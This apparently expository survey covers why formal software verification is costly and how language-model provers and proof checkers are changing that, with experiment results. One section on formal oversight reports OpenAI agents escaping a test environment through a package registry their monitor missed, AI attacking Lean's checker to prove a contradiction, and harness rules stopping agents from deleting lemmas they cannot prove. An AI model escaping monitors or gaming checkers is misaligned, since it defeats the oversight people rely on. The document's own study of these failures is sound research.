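Symmetry reduction treats two states as the same if they differ only in which process is doing what. If the ten processes are identical and each can exchange messages with all the others, the checker only has to count how many processes are in each state, which leaves 1,001 cases. If they form a ring and each passes messages only to the next, the checker can merge only states that are rotations of each other, which leaves about 977,000 cases. If all ten are different, symmetry reduction doesn't lower the number of cases. The order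 of two steps often makes no difference, and partial-order reduction then lets the checker try just one order. The number of remaining cases still tends to grow exponentially.

Symbolic methods represent many states with one formula instead of listing them, so "x is between 1 and 1,000" covers a thousand states. They can handle systems orders of magnitude larger, but they are sensitive to how the user models the problem. The size of a binary decision diagram, one common representation, can vary dramatically with the order in which the user lists the variables.

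Abstraction simplifies a system by discarding detail, such as by recording only whether a counter is zero or positive. The simplified system can do everything the real one can, so if it has no errors, neither does the real one. But it can also do things the real system can't. After subtracting one from a positive counter, the checker has to allow for zero even if the real counter stood at five, which can cause a false alarm. Some tools use each false alarm to restore just enough detail to rule it out. This can work very well, but sometimes the tool keeps adding detail and never finishes.

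No future algorithm will remove these limits altogether. Most interesting questions about programs with unbounded integers or memory are undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program by supplying the argument themselves, as the seL4 team did.

### Why a harmless edit can break a proof

The SMT solvers behind auto-active verifiers are fragile for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the program is correct. The verifier translates the annotated program into logical formulas, many of which apply to every number or every list. The solver can't try every list, so it picks particular cases. A common method is to give each general fact a trigger, a pattern of symbols. Whenever an expression in the problem matches the pattern, the solver adds the corresponding case of the fact.

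Suppose the general fact is that sorting any list x leaves its length unchanged, and the trigger is sort(x). When sort(a) appears, the solver adds the statement that sort(a) has the same length as a. If the proof also needs this fact for a list b, but sort(b) appears nowhere, the solver may never add it. A trigger can also fire too often. Take the fact that f(n) is less than f(n + 1) for every n, with the trigger f(n). If f(0) appears, the solver adds a statement that contains f(1). That term matches the trigger too, so the solver adds a statement that contains f(2), and so on until time runs out.

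Success therefore depends on which expressions appear in the formulas and which ones the solver tries first. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions does not change what the formulas mean, but it can change how the solver searches, so a proof that used to take seconds may reach the time limit. The user learns only that the proof failed and gets little help deciding what to change, because the annotations affect the solver only indirectly.

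Amazon Web Services uses Dafny heavily and has contributed to its development. According to Donaldson, it named this instability as one obstacle to Dafny's adoption and published advice on structuring code to reduce the risk. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025) reported the delays to Amazon's authorization engine. It shows that a company put a large auto-active proof into production, but also that the proof became harder to maintain as the code grew. This suggests some caution about Ironclad's low ratio of proof to code, because counting lines leaves out the time people spend getting a solver to accept them.

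### GPUVerify and the turn to fuzzing

Researchers often try out a formal method on a small, simplified language, but real code has macros, inline assembly, libraries and complicated build systems. The developers of Coverity, a commercial program analyser, first had to parse the many dialects of C that their customers' compilers accepted. Free software such as Clang now does much of the parsing, but a verifier's developers still have to decide how to handle every odd feature of the language.

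Verification is also hard for teams, because proof assistants take a long time to learn and a small change in the code may require a large change in a proof that someone else wrote. Members of the seL4 project wrote that the pieces of a proof would ideally have small, stable interfaces, but rarely do. They still managed to divide the work by designing the structure of the main proofs with this in mind.

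Donaldson tried to avoid most of these difficulties with GPUVerify, which his group at Imperial College London began developing in 2011 with collaborators at Microsoft Research. It checked graphics processor (GPU) programs for only one kind of error, the data race. A GPU runs the same program in thousands of threads at once. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. For example, if each thread i writes to position i of an array and reads position i + 1, thread 4 may read position 5 before or after thread 5 writes to it. The problem was narrow enough for a small team to tackle. The group used Clang to read real GPU programs and automated the proofs so that programmers wouldn't have to write them.

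GPUVerify relied on two simplifications. Threads in many GPU programs coordinate only at barriers, points where each thread waits for the others. If such a program has no races, it gives the same result whatever order the threads run in, so the tool has to examine only one order. And since a race always involves exactly two threads, the tool needs to check only two arbitrary threads, assuming that the others might have written anything to shared memory. One proof then covers all 499,500 pairs in a program with a thousand threads.

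The solver also needed invariants for loops, such as a statement of which memory locations each thread can touch. GPUVerify generated many candidates from patterns common in real GPU programs, then repeatedly discarded any it could not prove until the remaining ones could be proved together. This worked for most programs in the public benchmark collections, where the tool found several real races. Rightware, a Finnish benchmarking company, used it to check its own collection and found a defect.

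When GPUVerify failed to guess the right invariant, it reported a possible race that users couldn't distinguish from a real one. Adding more guesses made it slower and its running time harder to predict. Switching SMT solvers could change the results dramatically, and simplifying a program sometimes made it much slower to verify, often for no apparent reason. The two-thread simplification also caused false alarms in programs that were race-free only because of values other threads had written. Donaldson concludes that the unpredictability of automated reasoning limited the tool more than the size of GPU programs did.

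When he gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether they could trust the compiler that translated the verified program for the GPU. A collaborator suggested testing such compilers with randomly generated programs, and an undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, built a tool to do it. It found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial compilers. The tool produced no false alarms and had no solver to adjust, and developers fixed the bugs.

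Donaldson's group later tested compilers for graphics programs, where proof was not an option because the language standards allow so much variation in rounding that a program has no single correct image. The group's tool, GraphicsFuzz, rewrote a program in ways that should not change its meaning and compared the images before and after. It found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver the group tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. Google bought the resulting company in 2018.

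Fuzzing found more bugs for less work, at least in compilers that had plenty of them. It did not show that the compilers were free of bugs afterwards, and Donaldson does not claim that it did. He still used formal methods where the problem was small. With engineers at Google, his group wrote a compact formal model of some confusing rules in SPIR-V, a standard language that GPU compilers use internally. A tool then searched for examples, up to a limited size, that exposed problems. The work led to simpler rules, which are now part of the SPIR-V standard.

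### What the project records leave out

The seL4 and CompCert records are good evidence of how much work experts needed to finish a proof, but weaker evidence of what an average project would need, because teams that give up seldom publish their person-years. One exception is UCLA Secure Unix, an operating-system project of the late 1970s. Klein reports that it finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in 5 person-years. The simplifications that made verification possible also made the system about ten times slower. seL4, by contrast, could pass messages nearly as fast as comparable unverified systems, although in 2009 the proof did not yet cover the fastest version of its message-passing code.

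seL4 is also unlike most software in that its designers wanted to verify it from the start. During the first stage of the proof the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half of them for the convenience of the proof, and they later made 54 changes to the C code for the same reason. The owners of an existing product might not be willing or able to do this. On the other hand, many programs have parts that are easier to separate than those of seL4, which could make them cheaper to verify per line.

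There are few other projects to compare. Kleppmann observed in 2025 that formal verification was still mostly done in research projects, and was uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. Companies that considered a proof and decided against it have no costs to report. Even Klein's figure of 6 person-years for repeating the work on a second operating-system kernel like seL4 is the developers' own estimate.

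## The argument that methods which scale with compute can join the two

People wrote the seL4 proof by hand, which took 11 person-years. If computers could write such proofs, the price of a proof would depend mostly on the price of computing, which has fallen for decades. The main argument for expecting this starts from an essay about the history of AI.

### Sutton's lesson from the history of AI

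In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use computing power have been the most effective in AI, by a large margin. The alternative is to build in what people know about a subject. This is one of the few ways to improve a program when computing power is fixed, as it appears to be over a typical project. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it is available a few years later, and a simpler program that can use it takes the lead.

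The chess program that beat world champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

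Sutton saw the same pattern each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a program, which helps in the short term and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's argument generalises from a few cases he picked with hindsight, so it is a reason to expect the same in another field, but not proof. He also conceded that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, though he thought they tend to in practice because researchers who spend time on one have less for the other. Even the vision networks in his example have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

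### Proving as a search problem

Zhang (2025), in *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?*, applied Sutton's lesson to formal methods. To verify a program, someone has to write a proof that a verifier accepts as showing that the program meets its specification. Developers currently do most of this work themselves, with help from rule-based tools. One such tool, Basilisk, generates proof fragments from structures that recur in certain proofs, and people then assemble the fragments. Zhang doubts that any set of rules could do the whole job, because proofs depend too much on the particular program and the verifier's quirks.

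The argument has four premises:

1. In the long run, search and learning with more computing power outperform methods built on expert knowledge.
2. Proving that a program meets its specification is a search for a text that a checker accepts.
3. The checker is an exact judge. It accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones, without human help.
4. Once the checker has accepted a proof, nobody needs to read it.

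If all four are true, computing power can replace most of the skilled labour in verification, and proofs will get cheaper as computing does.

Verification fits Sutton's pattern better than speech or vision does. Like chess and Go, it has exact rules, so a program can check whether it has succeeded without human judgment. But a Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, whereas a program that learns to prove theorems needs somebody to supply theorems of the right difficulty.

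Nobody needs to read a proof when the checker first accepts it. Zhang concludes that AI can write sloppy proofs without much practical downside. But programs change, and a sloppy proof may be harder to repair. With an SMT solver, even renaming a variable can break a proof. If a model does the repairs, sloppiness wastes computing time instead of people's time, which may be acceptable. Such a proof still doesn't meet Manin's standard that a good proof makes us wiser.

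### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

The other two premises rest on results from the 1930s. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D must be wrong, so H cannot exist.

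Verification has the same limit. Any program P can be turned into a new program that simulates P harmlessly and then deletes a file that its specification protects. The new program violates its specification exactly when P halts. A tool that could decide whether any given program meets its specification could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

Checking a finished proof is mechanical. Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the steps one by one.

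A computer could also search for a proof by checking every possible text in order of length. If a proof exists, the search will eventually find it. If not, the search never stops, and even a long run of failures doesn't show that there is no proof. There is no general way to calculate when to give up. If we could compute, for every statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, we could check every text up to that limit and so decide whether any statement is provable. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general method can decide this either. Finding a proof can therefore be arbitrarily hard, even for a short statement.

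Blind search becomes infeasible long before these limits matter, because an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10⁴⁰⁰ texts of 200 characters. A language model helps by producing plausible candidates first.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, prove that no such model can remove the underlying limit. They consider a loop in which a model proposes candidate proofs and a checker tests them, reporting failure if none passes within a computable number of attempts. However good the model is, the loop reports failure for infinitely many provable statements. If there were only finitely many such mistakes, we could list them in a table and use it with the loop to decide provability, which no algorithm can do.

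This limit may matter little in practice, because those statements may include none that anyone wants to prove. The same limit did not stop people from verifying seL4. Donaldson suspects that language models are good at writing proofs because the task is more like programming than like solving the hardest search puzzles.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is

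1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

On average, three of the 60 proofs are correct. Without a checker, somebody would have to read all 60 to find them. With a checker, a computer can discard the failures, so the model and checker together produce a correct proof about 95% of the time, even though each attempt has only a 5% chance of being correct.

Checking is even more valuable for long arguments. If each step of a 200-step argument has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument, unchecked, is right with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Starting again after every failure would take seven or eight complete attempts on average. If a checker tests each step as the model writes it, the model needs only about 202 attempts at single steps to finish. A 1,000-step argument would take about 23,000 complete attempts without step-by-step checking, but only 1,010 attempts at single steps with it. Real proofs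 are less tidy, because a step can be valid and still lead nowhere, but the calculation shows why it helps to divide a long proof into lemmas that a computer can check separately.

In practice, attempts by the same model are not independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of proving any given theorem in half of a set, and no chance of proving the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but 60 attempts at each theorem will prove only about half of them. More attempts hardly help after that, although a better model or a hint from a person might.

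No number of attempts will produce a correct proof of a false statement. But if the checker has a flaw, more attempts make it more likely to accept an incorrect proof. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting the flaw, sixty attempts will almost certainly miss it, but a million attempts have a 63% chance of exploiting it at least once.

Proof checkers do have such flaws. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel that came to light with the help of an OpenAI model. A later version fixed three more problems that OpenAI had found by having AI attack the checker. An OpenAI agent used one of them to construct two different "proofs" of a contradiction. Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past the checker, because it is a small piece of code that is itself verified, is therefore too strong as a general claim.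 A second, independent checker reduces the risk, as does a kernel small enough for people to inspect. Checkers are very reliable but not perfect, and they need to be more reliable when powerful models are searching for their weaknesses.

With a sound checker, letting a model retry failed proofs addresses two of the old complaints. Formal methods researchers objected that learned systems are unreliable, but here the checker rejects the model's errors, so they waste only computing time. Critics of formal methods objected that proofs take years of skilled labour, but here the model does most of that labour. Both are needed, because people would have to find the model's errors if there were no checker, and write the proofs themselves if there were no model.

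### Kleppmann's prediction

Kleppmann made the economic version of this argument in December 2025. He wrote that for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Cheaper proofs would be worth their cost for much more software.

His prediction has three parts:

- formal verification is about to become vastly cheaper;
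- AI-generated code needs verification, so that people can skip reviewing it and still be sure that it works;
- the precision of formal verification makes up for the imprecise and probabilistic nature of language models.

He concluded from these that verification was likely to go mainstream in the foreseeable future. When he wrote, an expert still had to guide the model, but he could imagine full automation within a few years. He suspected that culture would then hold verification back more than technology would.

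Experiments and project records can test the forecast about cost. The claim about review is true only of the properties in the specification. Kleppmann compared a future in which people don't read AI-generated code to today, when they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. But a compiler does the same job for every program, so many people can examine and test what it is supposed to do. Each new application needs its own specification, which perhaps only a few people will read.

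### Overseeing AI by checking its work

Some researchers want to use the gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it to supervise AI systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. A proof checker is a good example of a weak overseer, since it can't find a difficult proof but can check one. Miyazono's *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications* presented an early version of the idea, in which AI systems produce intermediate outputs that others can verify.

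Max von Hippel, co-founder of a company that translates informal statements into formal ones, credits the name "scalable formal oversight" to Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono in his post *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. His *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes the basic method. A person asks an AI for a program, such as a calculator app, and a proof that the program has certain properties. A proof assistant then checks the proof. Because the proof is about the program rather than the neural network that wrote it, the person doesn't have to know how the model works or whether it is trustworthy.

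Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how much reading formal proof could save. The proof takes hundreds of pages, but the statement is short. Once both are written in Lean, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof at all.

Supporters disagree about how far this can go. Miranda thinks most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, even love. Von Hippel is more cautious. The method works only for things that people can prove or disprove, so it will not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. It also costs more than having no safety system, which gives companies a reason not to use it. A capable system might attack the checker, or write a program that satisfies the specification but is harmful in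 a way nobody thought to rule out.

Scalable formal oversight also includes monitors that block an AI system's forbidden actions while it runs. A monitor works only if every action passes through it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim explain that the agents left through the package registry, a route that the monitor did not cover. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but not for the vulnerabilities that the agents used. Kang and Kim recommend designing containment systems so that people can prove them safe before use. Such a proof would still depend on whether its model of the environment included the registry.

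One reader of von Hippel's post asked whether the research might backfire by making possibly misaligned agents better at programming. Von Hippel shared the concern, but guessed that AI would surpass people at software engineering within two years in any case. He would rather have formal methods ready by then.

### Computing power does not supply the specification

The retry argument works for proofs because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A computer can't check a specification in the same way, so although a model can suggest 60 specifications as easily as 60 proofs, a person has to choose between the specifications.

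Dafny can catch some mistakes in a specification but not others, as Zhang's sorting example shows. The specification compares the items at positions i and j whenever i is less than j, but doesn't require those positions to exist in the list. Dafny would report this mistake because a position might be out of range. If Zhang had instead left out the line that requires the output to contain the same items as the input, Dafny would report nothing, and a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

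Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, and considers this progress because specifications are much easier and quicker to write than proofs. seL4 partly supports his view, since its abstract specification is far shorter than its proof. But the specification is more than half as long as the C code, so reading it carefully is still a substantial job.

*FormalJudge* (2026), a proposal for supervising agents, says the main barrier is translating ordinary language into formal specifications. It would have neural networks extract individual facts and leave all the logical reasoning to solvers. This rules out errors of logic, but a solver given a wrong fact can still reach a wrong conclusion.

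A reader of *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argued, and its author agreed, that better tools for writing specifications would shift the problem without solving it, because a machine can check what follows from a specification but not whether the specification describes the world accurately.

### Donaldson's four problems, reconsidered

Donaldson has reconsidered each of his four problems of scale in the light of language models.

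Donaldson expects the largest change to be in writing proofs and invariants, which are hard for people to produce but easy to check by machine. With AI, he made rapid progress on a sizeable proof about random data generation, though he had never used Lean before. He also thinks that tools for real programming languages now take much less effort to build, at least as prototypes. Researchers therefore have less reason to avoid this work, though it is not yet clear whether models can also produce high-quality software that lasts.

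Models may make proofs easier for teams to share and maintain. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues objected that verifying a modified program may be as hard as starting again. There is growing evidence that models can repair a proof after someone changes the code, and if that becomes routine, the objection will be much weaker. Models also let people use proof assistants with less training. However, Donaldson suspects that asking a model for help at every obstacle will leave fewer people with deep expertise, since people often learn by being lost for a while. All these benefits depend on access to the best models, which use a lot of computing power.

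He is less optimistic about automatic methods such as model checking, because even a capable language model cannot shrink a system's state space. An agent could adjust a solver's options, invariants and triggers when a proof breaks, and models could help researchers try out new algorithms, but neither would remove the underlying limits.

These doubts are more compatible with the argument from computing power than they seem. If a model writes a proof, nobody has to explore every state, because an invariant can cover all of them at once. People used model checking partly because it needed no proof, an advantage that matters less if a machine can write one. But when a model can't find a suitable invariant, users still have to rely on the older algorithms, which have the same limits as before.

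### Algorithms and hardware in SAT solving

Automated reasoning's own history provides a test of how much computing power contributes to progress. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. SMT solvers and many model checkers rely on SAT solving. A fast method for every SAT problem would also let computers find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one.

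Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared about twenty years of progress in algorithms with twenty years of progress in hardware. They ran three older solvers, from 1996 to 2003, on a 2019 computer, and three newer ones, from 2016 to 2019, on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. They also ran the older solvers on the old computer and the newer solvers on the new one. The average numbers of problems solved were:

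| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Newer solvers | 94 | 191 |

The newer solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than the older solvers on the new one. The two teams of three solvers tied at 124 problems, counting each problem that at least one solver on the team solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

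One of the main advances was clause learning. When a solver's choices lead to a contradiction, it identifies which of them caused it and records a rule against that combination. In the same experiment, Donald Knuth's implementation of clause learning solved 31 problems on the old computer, while his basic version of the earlier method solved only 4 on the new one. But with a step that first simplifies the formula, the earlier method solved 45 on the new computer, so better hardware could sometimes make up for an older algorithm.

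Fichte and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for other problems or solvers. They chose problems that were neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones. Researchers had often used the same collection of problems to tune solvers, which may have favoured the newer ones. However, some newer solvers seem to be designed for modern hardware. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, came last of the three newer solvers on the old computer and first on the new one.

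This history counts against simply waiting for faster computers, since researchers had to invent the better algorithms. But those algorithms also made better use of additional computing power, which supports Sutton. The new computer let the older solvers solve 27 more problems on average, and the newer ones 97 more. Clause learning is a general way of searching, not a collection of facts about particular problems, so it is close to the kind of method Sutton recommends.

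### A division of labour

Critics can also point out that the checker is the kind of tool Sutton advised against, because people have built their own discoveries about logic into it. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, Cook replies to Sutton that logic is often the right choice even for large problems. He recommends SAT and SMT solvers when people can write down the requirements, but considers statistical methods better for a system that is supposed to do everything.

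The kernel, however, is more like the rules of chess than the hand-written chess strategies in Sutton's essay. Programmers have to build the rules into even the simplest search program. The strategies correspond to tactics and to tools like Basilisk, in which people encode their knowledge of how to find proofs. Sutton's lesson suggests that learning will replace these, but gives no reason to replace the kernel.

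Kang and Kim go further and argue that this division of labour is necessary. The model alone chooses which candidates to try, but the guarantee for each accepted proof comes entirely from the checker. Their conclusion depends on their definition of assurance, under which a statement is assured only if someone has a formal derivation of it. Anyone who wants a proof will need a checker however good the model becomes, though a person content with a model that is right 99.9% of the time can do without one.

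Even if the argument succeeds, logic is still needed to check proofs. Learned models take over the search for them, which is what made formal methods so expensive. Where nobody can write the specification, as with recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, there is no formal property to prove, so more computing power gives us a better classifier but not a proof that it is right.

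## Experiments on machine-written proofs

If the argument from computing power is right, general models should overtake provers built around human ideas about how to find a proof. Researchers have been testing automatic provers on large collections of human-written proofs since at least 2019, so there are results to compare with this prediction.

### Provers with a built-in search strategy

The usual test takes a finished development in a proof assistant, hides the proofs, and counts how many of the theorems a program can prove again. For Rocq, one widely used collection is CoqGym. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, collected the published results of earlier systems, including these four:

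| System | Year | How it builds a proof | Theorems attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 2019 | predicts one tactic at a time and searches the tree of possible proofs | 13,137 from CoqGym | 12.2% |
| PALM | 2024 | writes a whole proof, then repairs it by fixed rules | 10,842 from CoqGym | 40.4% |
| Rango | 2025 | looks up similar proofs before predicting each tactic | 10,396 from CoqStoq | 32.0% |
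| Cobblestone | 2026 | splits the goal into smaller goals and proves them separately | 100 from CoqGym | 48% |

In each case the designers decided in advance how the program would search for a proof, and the learned model filled in only part of that procedure.

The rows are not directly comparable. CoqStoq contains some of the CoqGym projects along with others, such as CompCert. Cobblestone's score comes from only 100 theorems, so it could easily be off by ten points in either direction. ASTactic's 12.2% is for the learned model alone, whereas PALM can also call a hammer, a tool that translates a goal for automatic solvers and turns their answer back into a proof. The choice of theorems matters a lot even for a single program. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Rango on 1,717 theorems that are in both CoqGym and CoqStoq. It proved 41.6% of them,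 almost ten points more than on CoqStoq as a whole.

The table shows that systems with a fixed strategy were still proving fewer than half of the theorems they attempted, but it doesn't show how fast provers improved. Most of those theorems were about data structures and single-threaded programs, which are easier to verify than multithreaded ones.

### Aria: a general agent and a strict checker

Kan and colleagues built Aria, a system that leaves the strategy to the model. It gives each lemma to Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, running on Claude Opus 4.7. Neither the agent nor the model is specialised for proofs.

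Their main test was Iris, a Rocq library for separation logic. Separation logic lets people reason about one region of memory without considering the rest, and Iris extends it to programs whose threads share memory. A proof in Iris has to cover every order in which the threads can act, so a single lemma can take an expert hours or days. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers deleted the lemma's proof but kept its statement, the definitions around it and the libraries it depends on.
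2. The agent read these files and wrote a proof. It had no network access and no version history, so it could not look up the deleted one.
3. The harness blocked any edit that left part of the proof blank, assumed the result as an axiom or imported another library. It also stopped any tactic that ran for more than 300 seconds.
4. Rocq checked the file. If a step failed, the harness returned the line number, the error message and the goal that was still open at that point.
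5. The agent revised its proof in the same session, with its earlier attempts and errors in view. It could retry up to 30 times.
6. Once Rocq had accepted a proof, a second agent rewrote it in the style of the Iris library, and Rocq checked each new version.

Suppose the agent is proving that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and it tries to use the assumption P to prove Q. The harness points to that line and reports that Q is still unproved. The harness also confirms that the lemma is still in the file and unchanged. Otherwise the agent could delete a lemma it couldn't prove, and Rocq would accept what was left.

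Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas that have complete human proofs in the four core modules of Iris. It proved 3,373 of them (79.2%) at the first attempt. The other 884 needed about two and a half retries on average, and the most any lemma needed was 28, just under the limit. The run took about 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma, though one lemma took nearly five hours.

The same method proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries, taken from a project that uses Iris to show that Rust is safe. It also proved all 318 lemmas in reglang, a library about regular languages. Earlier provers such as Rango had proved barely one in eight of these.

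### What Aria's perfect score leaves open

Iris has been public since 2015, so Opus 4.7 may have seen these proofs during training. Cutting off the network stops the agent from looking up a proof but not from reproducing one it saw in training. Kan and colleagues report that Aria's proofs differ from the originals, except for trivial one-line proofs. However, they give no measure of the difference, and a model that has learned a proof could still write it differently.

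A smaller test better controls for memorized proofs. Volunteers are translating Iris into Lean, and Kan and colleagues chose three files that nobody had translated yet, so there were no Lean proofs to memorize. Aria proved all 72 lemmas in them in under two hours, 90.3% at the first attempt. But proofs of the same mathematics in Rocq were public, so the arguments may have been in the model's training data, even though it had to write them in Lean.

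People had also done a good deal of the work before Aria started by choosing the definitions, stating the lemmas, and dividing the library into 4,257 pieces they knew to be provable. Comparing the Lean files with the corresponding Rocq files gives some idea of how much this division helps. The Rocq files contain 49 larger lemmas, and Aria proved 75.5% of those at the first attempt, taking 149 seconds per lemma instead of 97. The two proof assistants differ in other ways, so the size of the lemmas may not be the only cause. In a new project, nobody knows beforehand which lemmas are true or which will be useful. The seL4 team, for example, had to find its invariants as well as prove them.

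Finally, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the computing time. Researchers usually do this with an ablation, in which they remove or change one part of a system at a time and measure the result. Kan and colleagues changed only the model, and only on the 40 lemmas of one file. Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, an open model, both proved all 40, but Kimi succeeded at the first attempt on 55% of them, against 72.5% for Opus, and took about seven times as long. These proofs were short. Elsewhere in the library, Kimi often failed at proofs of more than about fifty lines even after 30 retries, while Opus could write proofs of over 200 lines. This suggests that retries can make up for a weaker model on easy lemmas but not on hard ones.

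### Feedback, memory and thinking time

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) ran such ablations in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, though on mathematics rather than software. They randomly chose 100 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American undergraduate competition, written as Lean theorems. They first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, with no tools and no chance to revise a failed proof. Even with 20 independent attempts at each problem, it proved only about 5% of them. It almost never proved the hardest theorems, however many attempts it had, as one would expect if it kept repeating its mistakes.

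They then added one component at a time. Feeding the checker's error messages back to the model improved results the most. A memory of earlier attempts helped the next most, because a model given only its last attempt tended to repeat earlier errors. The best kind of memory was a short set of notes that the agent kept for itself. An agent with these notes proved 7% more theorems on average than one given its last five attempts in full, and it cost 20% less. A tool for searching Lean's mathematical library helped too, but less.

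On their own, all the models tested proved about 5% of the theorems. With the full agent, the Claude models proved about three times as many as Google's Gemini models, which often tried to import parts of Lean's library that were out of date or did not exist. When Opus 4.5 could write up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before each answer, it did as well as it did with a 10,000-token limit and twice as many attempts, at a much lower cost.

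These results qualify the argument from computing power. Simply repeating an attempt, as in the earlier calculation, helped very little. Extra computation helped more when the model could use the errors the checker reported or reason for longer.

The minimal agent proved 54.7% of all PutnamBench problems. Hilbert, a much more elaborate system that repeatedly splits a theorem into subgoals, proved 55.9% but used over a hundred times as many tokens. Across PutnamBench and four other collections, the minimal agent cost an average of $12.60 per problem, including failures. However, it could search the web, where people discuss competition problems, so some of its successes may have started from a published solution.

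### AlphaProof and specialised training

Google DeepMind, by contrast, trained AlphaProof specifically to prove theorems. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and its parameters are adjusted to make whatever succeeded more likely. AlphaProof builds each proof line by line, searching through a tree of possible next steps. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and, according to Requena and colleagues, proved 56% of the problems in PutnamBench.

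The minimal agent came within about a point of that score using a general model with no special training for proofs. Seed-Prover 1.5 scored much higher, at 87.9%, and can use the equivalent of ten days' computing on one specialised chip for a single problem. When Requena and colleagues wrote, Aleph Prover led the public ranking, and its developers had not published a description of how it works.

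Specialised training is still competitive, as Seed-Prover 1.5 shows, though that system also revises its proofs after errors, searches the library and breaks proofs into lemmas. Line-by-line search of the kind AlphaProof used has fallen behind. The leading systems on PutnamBench now write whole proofs and correct them, much as Aria does.

### Evidence that engineering still pays

Other experiments favour careful design by people. In *ROCQSMITH*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026) asked whether software could replace the engineer who tunes a proof agent. They used several automatic methods to improve a plain agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 60 training theorems. Then they tested the results on 150 other theorems from a Rocq project about how processors order memory operations. The plain agent proved 19% of them, and the best automatically improved versions proved 43%. A hand-designed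 agent using the same model, with separate stages for planning, criticism and looking up similar proofs, proved 53%.

Most of the automatic gain came from simply copying up to four successful runs into the agent's instructions, which raised its score from 19% to 40% after 45 minutes of preparation. Evolving the instructions over 32 hours left the agent slightly worse than at the start. A third method, which rewrote the agent's control program over 70 hours, reached 17%, so in this experiment more computing time did not make up for the lack of an engineer.

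Tu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with AutoRocq, also built on GPT-4.1. AutoRocq records the proof as a tree of goals and can search Rocq for relevant lemmas, such as every known fact in which one product is at most another. People designed these tools, but the model decides when to use them. AutoRocq proved 48.0% of the 1,717 theorems, compared with 41.6% for Rango.

They also made a harder collection, partly to avoid theorems whose proofs the model might have seen. From 131 small C programs they generated 641 lemmas that must hold for the programs to be correct. No proofs of these existed, and nobody knows whether all of them can be proved. AutoRocq proved 198, or 30.9%, and the next best system proved 179. AutoRocq also proved 12 of 60 lemmas about functions in the Linux kernel, and 18 once it could also call a hammer.

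To test whether AutoRocq's results came from its model or its design, Tu and colleagues also ran Rango with GPT-4.1. On a sample of 70 lemmas, Rango proved 8 and AutoRocq proved 31. AutoRocq proved about 21 when it could not search for lemmas. The comparison with Rango is a little unfair, because Rango's designers built it around a model they had trained for it, and it did better with that model. The drop without search is better evidence that the tools helped.

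Both studies used a model from early 2025, so they provide limited evidence about newer ones. A planning stage written by an engineer helps a lot when the model plans badly, but the benefit may be small if the model already plans well.

### Two studies of seL4

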